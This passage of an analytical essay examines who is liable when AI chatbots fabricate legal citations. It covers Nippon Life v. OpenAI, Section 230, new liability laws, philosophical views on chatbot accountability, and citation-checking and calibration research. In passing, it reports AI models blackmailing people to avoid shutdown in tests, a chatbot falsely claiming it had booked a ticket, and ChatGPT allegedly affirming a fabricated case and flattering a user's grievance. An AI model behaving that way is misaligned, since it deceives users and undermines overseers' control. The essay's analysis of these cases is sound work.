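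Plaintiffs have begun to try the same idea in medicine. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had in effect practised medicine without a licence when it planned how she should reduce her medication (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In law, however, the main test of the idea comes from a chatbot user's opponent.

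### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre worked for the logistics company Nippon Express, whose employees had disability insurance from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. The account below is mostly the insurer's version, taken from the complaint it filed in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026 (Nippon Life, 2026). Dela Torre is not a party to that suit, so she has not had to answer it.

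She claimed benefits in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Nippon Life paid until November 2021, when it decided she was no longer disabled. She sued with the help of lawyers and settled on 2 January 2024. She gave up all claims connected with the policy in return for a payment, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

A year later she wrote to her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that the settlement might rest on errors or missing documents. He replied on 7 January 2025 that there were no such errors and the case could not be reopened. According to Nippon Life, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. It allegedly answered that he had dismissed her perspective and was trying to manipulate her emotionally. She then fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement.

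ChatGPT allegedly drafted a litigant's motion under Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a court reopen a finished case on certain grounds. In the motion, she argued among other things that her own lawyers had pressed her to sign a blank signature page. The motion cited paragraph (3) for this argument, a real provision that covers only misconduct by an opposing party. She filed it on 22 January 2025, two days before the one-year limit for such grounds. The judge denied it three weeks later, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

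By then she had started a second suit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to it. The insurer describes a stream of papers it calls baseless, including a subpoena in the closed case with five days to comply, accusations of forgery against one of its lawyers, and a demand that the same lawyer prove he had been hurt in an accident.

Accounts of the case disagree about how many papers there were. The National Law Review article gives at least 44, Kalish more than 60, and Product Law Perspective 58 to 66. The complaint itself lists more than any of them:

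| Suit | Papers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| First | Motion to reopen | 1 |
| First | Later motions (21), notices and statements (8), and a subpoena | 30 |
| Second | Motions, memorandums, demands, petitions and requests | 44 |
| Second | Requests that the court accept a fact without proof | 13 |
| Both | | 88 |

The complaint lists 14 of the last kind, but one of them also appears among the 44. Nippon Life says ChatGPT drafted or helped draft all of these papers. It bases this partly on their style, including "scales of justice" symbols in the headings that also appear in ChatGPT's answers. It puts its costs at about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 per paper.

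The complaint identifies only one fabricated case, in a request that Dela Torre filed on 29 April 2025. She cited "Carr v. Gateway, Inc., 944 F.Supp.2d 602, 609 (D.S.C. 2013)" as a decision that refused to send a dispute over employee benefits to arbitration. The volume has no such case. Page 602 falls within a ruling on overtime pay, and page 609 within one on job discrimination. When Nippon Life asked ChatGPT whether it knew the case, ChatGPT replied that it did and gave a summary.

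Bayles found that there is a real *Carr v. Gateway*, although the insurer concludes that the case exists only in Dela Torre's papers and the "mind" of ChatGPT. The Illinois Supreme Court decided the real case in 2011, and in it the computer company Gateway could not force customers into arbitration. It was a consumer case, unrelated to employee benefits. The false citation combined the real name and a partly similar outcome with an invented court, year, page and subject, so a quick search for the name might have reassured Dela Torre.

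#### What Nippon Life claims

The insurer makes three claims. Only the licensing claim closely resembles one that a user might bring.

To prove interference with a contract, Nippon Life must show that OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally and without justification caused Dela Torre to break it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew because Dela Torre had told ChatGPT. It also alleges that OpenAI monitors chats and designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged, but it names no employee who had read Dela Torre's chats.

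The claim for abuse of process requires an ulterior motive and an improper use of the court's procedures. Nippon Life describes Dela Torre's anger at length, but that was her motive, not OpenAI's, so Nippon Life argues that OpenAI aided and abetted her.

The claim for unauthorised practice of law depends less on anyone's state of mind, but the insurer, Nippon Life, based it on a statute about unlicensed individuals. Kalish points out that a separate Illinois law has banned corporations from providing legal services since 1917. That law looks like the more obvious basis for a claim against OpenAI, but Nippon Life didn't use it.

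Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants the court to declare that OpenAI broke the licensing law, and to bar the company from helping Dela Torre with legal matters or practising law in Illinois.

#### OpenAI's defence and the insurer's reply

OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the suit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) quotes its argument that ChatGPT is a tool that uses statistics to predict words, not a "person". OpenAI says ChatGPT therefore cannot practise law and has neither the knowledge nor the intent that the other two claims require. OpenAI also argues that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT, and that the judge in her own cases was the one to decide whether her arguments were proper.

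Nippon Life replied that it is suing OpenAI, not the chatbot. It argued that OpenAI is responsible for ChatGPT as a manufacturer is for its product, and that the way OpenAI trained the model showed its intent. This answers the objection that ChatGPT is not a person, since OpenAI is a corporation and can break the law whether or not its software can. The argument about intent is less convincing, because training a chatbot to be helpful to everyone is very different from intending to break up one insurer's settlement. The reply also draws on product liability, which is not among the claims in the complaint. The two sides then argued over whether AI agents can act with intent.

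The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it on 9 October 2026, and no ruling on OpenAI's motion appears to have been reported by early December.

#### What a ruling would mean for users

Nippon Life has an advantage over the tenant because it is suing over Dela Torre's chats, not its own. As a user, she accepted the cap on liability and promised not to rely on the output, but those terms should not bind Nippon Life. But Nippon Life did not itself rely on ChatGPT, so it could not sue for negligent misrepresentation.

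If OpenAI wins because it had no knowledge or intent, the tenant would lose little, since she can prove negligence without either. A ruling that the licensing law does not cover software would hurt her more. If Nippon Life wins, the money would go to an insurance company, and the precedent would mainly help parties whose opponents use chatbots.

The fabricated case also matters less to this suit than most accounts suggest. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the underlying failure was the design, not hallucination. If every case Dela Torre cited had been real, Nippon Life would still have had to answer nearly all the same filings. A court could rule for Nippon Life without deciding who is responsible for an invented precedent.

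If an insurer won, users could also lose access to AI legal help. McCreary told Bayles that restrictions after such a ruling might anger a lot of people. In the same article, Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts said that access to bad legal help "isn't really access to justice", but David Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, said that policymakers should consider people who can't afford a lawyer and whose alternative is an imperfect tool.

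### Immunity under Section 230

Website owners in the United States rarely have to pay for what their users write. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, a provider of an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. An AI developer that could use this protection might defeat most of the claims described above early.

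Section 230 probably doesn't protect an AI company from liability for a case its program fabricated. The law defines the provider of information as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing it. Reason argues that Congress protected companies that pass on other people's messages, not companies whose programs create new statements. No website or user had written *Varghese* before ChatGPT produced it.

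A March 2026 ruling in *Bouck v. Meta* supports this view. Investors said they lost money because of fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reports that the court refused to apply Section 230 because Meta's AI tool had allegedly written some of the false text. The court did apply it in a related case about Meta's algorithms spreading such advertisements. The Bouck investors later lost because federal securities law overrode their claims. The tenant could likewise overcome a Section 230 defense and still lose because she cannot prove that her reliance was justified.

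Liability could be harder to determine if a chatbot searches the web, finds an invented case on someone's blog and copies the passage word for word, because the developer could say that the blogger provided the information. That argument becomes weaker if the chatbot rewrites the passage or adds its own account of what the court decided. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* makes the same distinction between delivering content neutrally and transforming it.

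OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has not claimed full immunity. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Dick Durbin reminded him that he had agreed in a podcast that Section 230 doesn't cover generative AI. Altman replied that companies like his bear a lot of responsibility for their tools, but that "tool users do as well". Marcus reprints the exchange in *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all*. Altman's statements don't bind a court, and OpenAI could still use Section 230 as a defence.

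### New and proposed laws

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, can presume that a product was defective. A company can't exclude this liability in its terms of use.

These rules would remove several of the tenant's difficulties, but not the most important one, which is the type of loss covered. The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Under its preamble, purely economic loss should not by itself lead to liability. A European litigant who has only paid a fine or lost a claim for money must therefore rely on national contract or negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate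 AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in these claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

New York's Senate Bill 7263 would prohibit chatbots from giving advice that only a licensed professional may give, and would let users sue for their losses. A company could not escape liability merely by telling users that they are talking to a machine. If the bill passed, the tenant could sue to recover her fine without having to show that a licensing law written for people also covers software. Legislators were still advancing the bill in spring 2026, when *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* described it. Opponents can argue that a developer's safest response would be to refuse legal questions from everyone in the state.

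Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue over defective design or inadequate warnings. Its definition of harm includes financial injury so, unlike the European rules, it could cover a fine. Congress had not passed it by autumn 2026.

Two other federal proposals would do less for the tenant. Durbin, Hawley and four other senators want to repeal Section 230, but their bill had not come to a vote by June 2026 as far as Marcus knew. Repeal would change little for fabricated cases if Section 230 doesn't cover them now. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when professionals, such as lawyers, use AI to serve clients, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. The lawyer would remain responsible to the client.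 The bill would not protect developers when people use a chatbot without a professional, so the tenant's claim would remain as uncertain as it is today.

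## Whether an AI system can itself be held to account

Every lawsuit and bill described so far targets a company or a person. But the tenant got her false citation from a chatbot, and people usually blame bad advice on whoever gave it. If the chatbot itself could be held to account for the citation, it would matter less that its developer may not be.

### Advice from someone who can lose by it

A lawyer who cites an invented case can lose money, clients and the licence to practise. A friend who gives careless legal advice risks less, but will be embarrassed when it turns out to be wrong. In *Words Without Consequence* (2026), an essay for The Atlantic, MIT professor Deb Roy argues that a chatbot faces no comparable consequences for what it says. In a passage reprinted by MIT News, he writes that legal penalties and lost reputation presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse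 by what they say", which he thinks a language model is not.

Judge Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, made a similar point on 30 May 2023, while the lawyers in *Mata* were awaiting their penalty. He ordered lawyers in his court to certify either that they had not drafted a filing with generative AI or that a person had checked the AI's work against a traditional legal database or printed reports. He explained that lawyers swear an oath to uphold the law and represent their clients, but the people who program these systems do not, so the systems owe no allegiance to a client, the law or the truth.

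An oath alone protects nobody, since the lawyers in *Mata* had sworn one too. It matters because a lawyer who breaks it has something to lose, and that risk tells the client something about the advice. Suppose a lawyer gains *g* by offering a citation and loses *L* if it is false and someone notices, which happens with probability *q*. Offering it then pays only if:

chance that the citation is false < *g* ÷ (*q* × *L*)

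If the gain is $200, the loss $5,000 and the chance of discovery 80%, the limit is 5%. A client who knows roughly what her lawyer stands to lose can infer that he thinks the citation is at least 95% likely to be right. As *L* shrinks towards zero, the limit disappears, and the client can infer nothing about a citation's reliability from the lawyer's confidence. The inference also fails if the lawyer misjudges the risk, as Steven Schwartz did when he trusted ChatGPT.

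Information can be trustworthy even when its source has nothing to lose by being wrong. Lawyers rely on a legal database because it is nearly always right, though it faces no penalty for showing a wrong page number. A developer could also train a chatbot to state plainly only what is very probably true, which would make its confidence as informative as a careful lawyer's. But current training tends to remove expressions of doubt from a chatbot's answers, so readers can't yet treat its confidence as they would a lawyer's.

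### Whether a chatbot makes claims at all

Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* (2025) that today's chatbots do not assert anything. On their account, a speaker can make an assertion only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it talks to can penalize it socially. A base model fails the first requirement because its function is only to produce likely text. A chatbot trained to be correct may meet the first but still fails the second.

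Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the three conditions that Butlin and Viebahn attach to a social penalty:

- Other people keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to this.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users and testers keep track of chatbots' mistakes, and human judgements shape the models in training, so some chatbots may meet the first two conditions. Butlin and Viebahn think that none meets the third. To have interests that a loss of credibility could harm, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings, and they see little reason to believe that either is true of chatbots. They compare chatbots to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. The thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses, but nobody would say that it had made a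 claim and been penalised for it. The tenant's thumbs-down works like that button, but much less directly.

The philosophers Williams and Bayne find this too dismissive. Chatbots can switch between stating facts and telling a story, and they often defend a statement, give reasons for it or withdraw it when someone proves it wrong. Williams and Bayne therefore class some chatbot output as "proto-assertion", a borderline form of assertion that they derive from how assertion develops in people.

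The disagreement makes little difference to the tenant. She took "the court held" as a claim that somebody had vouched for, but on either view nobody with anything to lose had done so.

### Ratings, retraining and withdrawal as penalties

A person who is held to account normally understands the charge, answers for the conduct, has something to lose, and changes as a result. The table applies these conditions to what can happen to a chatbot after a false citation, with the fine in *Mata* for comparison.

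| | Understands the charge | Answers for it | Has something to lose | Changes because of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad rating | No | No | No | Perhaps slightly, in a later version |
| Lower test score | No | No | No, though the developer may lose customers | Only if the developer acts on it |
| Retraining | No | No | Doubtful | Yes, if it works |
| Withdrawal | No | No | Doubtful | No, the model just goes out of use |
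| Fine in *Mata* | Yes | Yes, by testifying | Yes | Probably |

If the tenant pastes the judge's order into the chat, the chatbot will probably produce text that summarises the charge and apologises. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz point out in *Chatbot apologies* that people apologise to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust, and they doubt that chatbots are the kind of agent that can do these things. The apology also has little effect outside the chat. Unless the developer retrains the model or adds a check, another user can receive the same false citation.

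Retraining is a better candidate for a penalty. Courts punish people partly to prevent a repeat, and retraining may do that more thoroughly than a fine. Obi's second motion contained 13 false items even though the judge had already let her off once. But when a developer corrects a model, the change reaches everyone who uses it. Accountability doesn't always require feelings either, since courts regularly fine companies, which have none. Daniel Gervais and John Nay argued in *Science* in 2023 that giving AI agents a legal form, such as a company, would give injured people an entity to sue.

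There is some evidence that models act as if they had something to lose. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites tests in which leading models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. If a system acts to prevent its own withdrawal, withdrawal might count as a loss to it.

The comparison with companies fails when it comes to who pays. When a company is fined, its owners lose money, and they can replace the managers at fault. An AI system has only the money someone gives it, so a developer could give it very little and tell injured users to sue the system instead of the developer. Air Canada made a similar argument when it called its chatbot a separate legal entity.

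The blackmail tests are also weak evidence that an AI system has an interest in staying in operation for its own sake. Hilbert notes that staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, so a system may resist shutdown merely because it could not finish its task. Even if a chatbot had such an interest, the prospect of being withdrawn would make it more careful with citations only if it connected the two while drafting.

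Developers also retrain and withdraw models when nothing has gone wrong. Of the eight ChatGPT models in the Princeton test, the mid-2024 version of GPT-4o gave the fewest false citations, but OpenAI still replaced it with later models, one of which did much worse. If developers withdraw accurate and inaccurate models alike, withdrawal can hardly be a penalty for inaccuracy.

Retraining a chatbot is more like recalling a car with faulty brakes than punishing someone. It can protect future users better than a punishment would, but it does not repay the tenant's $500 or deprive the chatbot of anything it clearly values. Treating retraining as punishment could also draw attention away from the company. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) point to increasing evidence that the public will blame an AI system itself for harm.

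### The responsibility gap

If the chatbot can't bear responsibility, perhaps nobody does. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. One of his examples, reprinted in Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, is a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great expense. People are normally responsible only for what they could control and foresee. Matthias argues that the manufacturer could do neither, because the lift had changed its own settings in use. He adds that the manufacturer might still be responsible for failing to warn of the danger.

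Some philosophers reply that such events are ordinary accidents, or that the company should have tested more. Their argument is stronger for fabricated cases than for the lift. OpenAI could not have predicted that ChatGPT would write *Varghese*, but it can now predict that its models will invent some cases, and its own researchers have helped to prove why. It also has a means of control, the automatic citation check. Unlike the maker of the lift, the developer decides when a chatbot's underlying model changes, because the model normally stays the same between releases.

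Hilbert concludes that current AI leaves no such gap. People choose what a system is trained to achieve, what it learns from and how it reaches the public, so every output traces back to somebody's decisions. He divides these decisions into five layers, which would apply to the tenant's citation roughly as follows.

| Layer | Who decides | Decision behind the false citation |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Developer and investors | To reward likely text, and later the answers people prefer |
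| Training | Developer | Which texts and human judgements to use |
| Deployment | Company that offers the chatbot | Whether to look up citations, and how to warn users |
| Use | Tenant | To ask for a supporting case and file it unchecked |
| Follow-up | Users and operators | Whether to correct the fault once it shows |

He compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The manufacturer chooses the odds but not how any throw lands. It is responsible for bad odds that it knew or should have known about. The more specifically someone intended the result, the greater their share of responsibility. A clear warning can shift part of the developer's share to the user.

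That last step doesn't settle the tenant's case, because a judge could accept all of Hilbert's reasoning and still put 90% of the fault on her for signing the filing after seeing a warning. A chain of decisions doesn't establish fault by itself, since safe products also result from people's choices. Hilbert sees American courts converging on the view that AI companies are responsible, but one of his four main cases is the Character.AI suit, in which the judge had only let claims go ahead. He also concedes that victims struggle to prove fault inside an opaque model and that the law is unclear about how to divide fault among several companies. For fabricated cases, then, the main difficulty is that the user can rarely make anyone else pay, even if others could be responsible.

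### Blame that falls on the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over the failure. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In one such case, recounted by Löhr, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the human driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

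Someone who files a fabricated case usually had more control than the operators Elish describes, because a quick lookup would have exposed the fabrication. Comparing a lawyer to those operators therefore excuses the lawyer too much. The comparison suits a self-represented person better if the chatbot misrepresented a real decision, since she may miss the error even after looking up the case. It fits the dismissed worker who missed her deadline in a different way, because no judge blames her but she bears the whole loss.

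Roy's remedy has the same difficulty. *Q&A* (Dizikes, 2026) reports that he wants someone to be answerable for every text in public life, whatever its origin. Court filings already meet this standard because a person signs each one. A judge can fine the signer, but the signer is often the person the chatbot misled. No one signs the advice a chatbot gives in private.

Löhr believes that chatbots create another gap, which dividing up blame in the usual way does not close. A person who makes a false statement owes that particular listener an explanation or an apology. Many philosophers fill this gap by treating the chatbot as a proxy for its owner, like an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to a shop to ask for flour. This works for Air Canada's chatbot, which gave information about the airline's own fares, but less well for ChatGPT, because OpenAI had no view on the tenant's eviction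 for the program to pass on.

Williams and Bayne object to the proxy account on similar grounds, because proxy speech normally has a clear principal whose claim it is. Löhr would rather broaden the idea of responsibility to cover chatbots. But holding a chatbot responsible in this broader sense doesn't help someone who wants $500 back unless a person or company also has to pay.

### Intent, or carelessness about the truth

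Some legal claims require intent, including two of Nippon Life's three, so it matters whether a chatbot's behaviour can count as intent. Judges usually infer what people intended from what they did. Graciela Dela Torre pursued her dispute with the insurer for months using papers that ChatGPT allegedly drafted, and a judge might infer a purpose from those papers, but the purpose came from her. Hilbert argues that the machine doesn't form intentions and that any purpose in its output comes from the people who built, deployed and prompted it. OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT is a tool is consistent with the machine having no intentions, but it leaves out the company's own part in any purpose the output has.

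A fabricated citation is hard to call intentional, because a model can produce one without aiming to say something false. The chatbot that learned to claim it had booked a ticket came closer to deceit, but people set up the training that rewarded the claim.

*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) uses the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident output that contains errors, misleading references or bias. It draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar and a speaker who does not care whether what he says is true. The paper argues that language models tell the truth only incidentally, because their training favours answers that convince people, and that developers are responsible for training them this way. It proposes a legal duty that would apply whether or not a model can intend anything. Developers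 would have to reduce careless speech by aligning their models with reliable sources through an open and democratic process.

They found little existing law to build on. European duties to tell the truth are few and mostly limited to particular professions, sectors or public bodies. The most promising precedent they found is a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions in its search box. One of the four instruments they hoped to use, the AI Liability Directive, has since been withdrawn.

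Wachter and colleagues are mainly concerned about gradual damage to science, education and democratic debate, so the duty they propose would not necessarily get the tenant her money back. They also consider subtle errors more dangerous than obvious hallucinations, so a misrepresented case would worry them more than a fabricated one, whose existence anyone can check.

A duty to tell the truth raises the question of who decides what is true. Court records can easily settle whether a cited case exists. But lawyers can disagree in good faith about whether a real decision supports an argument. When they do, a developer might meet the duty by having its chatbot tell the user that the point is disputed.

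## Measures that catch a false citation or move its cost to the developer

Almost every measure in force applies to the person who signs the filing and costs the developer nothing. Earlier checks could stop a false citation before anyone relies on it, and other measures could make the company whose chatbot wrote it pay part of the loss afterward.

| Measure | Link of the chain | Status in December 2026 | Who pays |
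|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up citations before the answer appears | Production | Possible, but no figures on its use in general chatbots | Developer |
| Training for calibrated confidence | Production and belief | Research, and some commercial models | Developer, and users who get fewer answers |
| Citation checkers | Filing | Available | Whoever runs the check |
| Verification rules | Filing | Adopted in Florida, Connecticut and one federal appeals court; proposed in Texas and, for lawyers, California | Signer |
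| Reporting court findings to developers | Feedback | No known duty | Courts and developers |
| Insurance and wider liability | Accountability | Liability bills, but no known duty to insure users | Developer, and perhaps its customers |

### Looking up every citation before the user sees it

A chatbot could check each citation against a case database before showing its answer, then delete or mark any it can't match. CourtListener already offers programmers an automatic lookup, which Liu and colleagues used in their tests. No developer of a general chatbot appears to have published how often its product runs such a check.

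The main difficulty is that free databases lack many real cases. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 citations from federal appeal briefs, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, about 10%. Most of the unmatched citations used reference numbers that Westlaw or LexisNexis assigns, such as "2019 WL 1396975".

If a chatbot writes 1,000 citations at GPT-5.1's error rate, about 66 will be false. The lookup should fail for those 66, but if 10% of real cases are missing, it will also fail for about 93 real ones. A chatbot that deleted every citation that failed would therefore remove more real precedents than invented ones. It would do better to keep the citation and add "I could not confirm this case", so the user knows what to check. There could be fewer false alarms in practice, since chatbots may use publishers' reference numbers less often than lawyers do.

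A lookup that checks whether a case exists does not catch a real case that is misrepresented. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%) in Charlotin's database in October 2026 involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. Some of those matters may also have involved fabricated cases.

A second model can catch some of these errors. In his test with missing holdings, Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if Perplexity's pplx-decider chose the same one. Wrong holdings fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, while correct answers fell only from 78.5% to 78.0%. The second model added about 1% to the cost. But the pair referred 12.7% of questions to a person even though a correct holding was available, compared with 3.0% for Gemini alone.

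Demir weighs the two kinds of error with a simple formula:

cost = *k* × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

Here *k* is how many times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. On his figures, the pair beats Gemini alone once *k* exceeds about 1.1. A lawyer with a good database can do a review in a few minutes, so accepting some unnecessary reviews to avoid wrong citations is clearly worthwhile. A tenant without a lawyer would have to do the review herself, perhaps without access to the court decision.

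The test by Demir and Canbaz also suggests that asking a second model helps. At least three of the seven models misjudged 290 of the 3,396 claims about court decisions, but only 8 were misjudged by all seven.

### Training a model to state its doubts

Developers can also train a model to report how likely its answer is to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the MIT paper that criticised all-or-nothing rewards, proposes a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives:

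reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The value *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one −0.01. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is:

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, *q*, equals its true chance of being right, *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², so it also rises as the model's answers improve. For a citation with a 10% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 90% gives an expected reward of −0.63, while a stated confidence of 10% gives 0.01.

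An answer of "I don't know" with a confidence of zero would score 0, slightly less than the honest guess. Training with this formula therefore teaches a model to label its guesses rather than withhold them. A developer who wants the model to abstain must add a cut-off, such as having the chatbot show no citation when its confidence is below 75%.

On questions about Wikipedia articles, the method cut a small model's calibration error to 0.03, compared with 0.37 under all-or-nothing rewards, with almost the same accuracy. Those questions had known answers. A legal database can show whether a cited case exists, but lawyers would have to judge whether it supports the argument.

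TypeSafe trained its decision model Jev with a related method that rewards the model when its probabilities match outcomes, but has not disclosed the details. Demir then trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 of his legal questions. One copy learned to imitate Jev's probabilities without seeing the correct answers, and another learned from the correct answers.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Picked a holding when none was right | Said "none" when a holding was right | Calibration error |
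|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.504 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.025 |
| Trained on correct answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.023 |

Both kinds of training produced good calibration, so a special reward isn't necessary. The questions may matter as much, since "none" was the right answer to some of them. The untrained model picked the fewest wrong holdings, but only because it answered "none" most of the time. Demir trained each copy only once, so small differences between the two may be due to chance.

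Each training run took about 90 minutes on one graphics card, so the computing cost is probably small compared with the revenue a developer could lose if customers left because the model was more cautious.

### Checking a draft before filing

Someone who already has a draft can run it through an AI citation checker. To find out how well such checkers work, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short excerpts. A thousand came from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and the researchers put errors into half of these. The other 300 were statements by language models of what a case had decided. The collection contains five kinds of error:

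- a citation that leads to no case;
- a case name that does not match the citation;
- a wrong page reference;
- a quotation with one or two words changed;
- a false account of what the court decided.

The researchers tested models on 390 of the excerpts. Each model worked as an agent that chose whether to look up a citation, search the web, open a decision or search its text. After each step, it updated a written record of what it had found correct, found false or not yet settled. It could take up to 30 steps per excerpt, and GPT-5 averaged 15.3. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, running Opus 4.8 with its own workflow and similar search tools.

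Three figures describe the results. Recall is the share of all errors that the checker finds. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| | GPT-5 as an agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |
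| Recall: non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Recall: wrong case name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Recall: wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Recall: altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Recall: false account of the decision | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Most of GPT-5's flags were false alarms. For every 100 errors, it would find about 84 and wrongly flag about 122 other passages. Claude Code would find about 63 and wrongly flag about 20. Checking an ordinary draft should produce more false alarms for each error found, because about a quarter of the citations in the collection were false, a far higher share than in the drafts by recent ChatGPT models.

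False alarms waste a lawyer's time, but they could lead a self-represented person to delete the one real precedent that helps her. She might still prefer GPT-5's long list if she can look up each item. Claude Code's lower recall also comes partly from missing errors in page references, which are usually the least harmful kind.

The results for non-existent cases probably overstate how well the checkers perform, because the researchers invented the names of the law reports as well as the numbers, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". ChatGPT, by contrast, cited *Varghese* to a real series. But an invented citation in a real series often leads to a different case, and GPT-5 also found every citation with a mismatched case name.

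GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, although half of them contained no more than two citations. It often wasted steps, repeating an identical citation lookup in 39.7% of the excerpts. Longer documents would be harder, and the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

GPT-5 also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made without AI, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, so a checker can be useful even to people who don't use chatbots.

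### Why closed databases disadvantage self-represented people

American court decisions are in the public domain, but no free service holds them all. The federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues cite prices of up to $100 for a single search in a commercial database. CourtListener, which is free, doesn't show whether later courts still follow a decision. It also lacks the official page numbers of some decisions, because those numbers come from commercial publishers' editions.

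AI checkers have the same gaps when they rely on free sources. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed 40 of the rest elsewhere. A law firm can check a flagged citation in Westlaw within a minute, but a self-represented person may have to travel to a law library or decide which to trust, the chatbot or the checker.

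The problem grows as chatbots cite less familiar cases, which free databases are more likely to lack. Liu and colleagues therefore want free public access to all case law. They point to Canada, where the non-profit service CanLII covers every court and is generally complete for decisions after 2001. That coverage made it reasonable for an Ontario tribunal to write that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

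Free access has not solved the problem in Canada, however. All 111 Canadian decisions that Law360 Canada found date from a time when anyone could have made that search. A free database helps people who know they need to check, so courts would also have to tell people to check.

### What courts require of the person who signs

American courts are rewriting their rules to say explicitly that whoever signs a filing must check its citations. The changes differ in what the signer must vouch for.

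Several of Florida's local courts had required people to disclose their use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) replaced these requirements with a single statewide rule, effective 15 June 2026. Everyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, now represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". After hearing from the signer, a judge may respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Local courts may no longer require people to disclose AI use or file AI certificates, but they can still warn people about the risks.

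The clause on authorities is strict because it has no knowledge limit, whereas signers vouch for the grounds of their filing only to the best of their knowledge. Read literally, the clause covers a lawyer who misspells "Plyler v. Doe" as "Plyer v. Doe", though a judge would be unlikely to punish that.

Texas has proposed a gentler rule. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would have anyone who signs a filing represent that they have verified it, including that its citations, quotations and holdings "are not fabricated". Judges would have to presume good faith and keep any penalty proportionate. Before striking a filing or dismissing a case, they would have to try a lesser penalty or explain why it would not work. The court expected the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026 but had issued no final order by 1 December,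 according to *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026), an article by the law firm Baker Botts.

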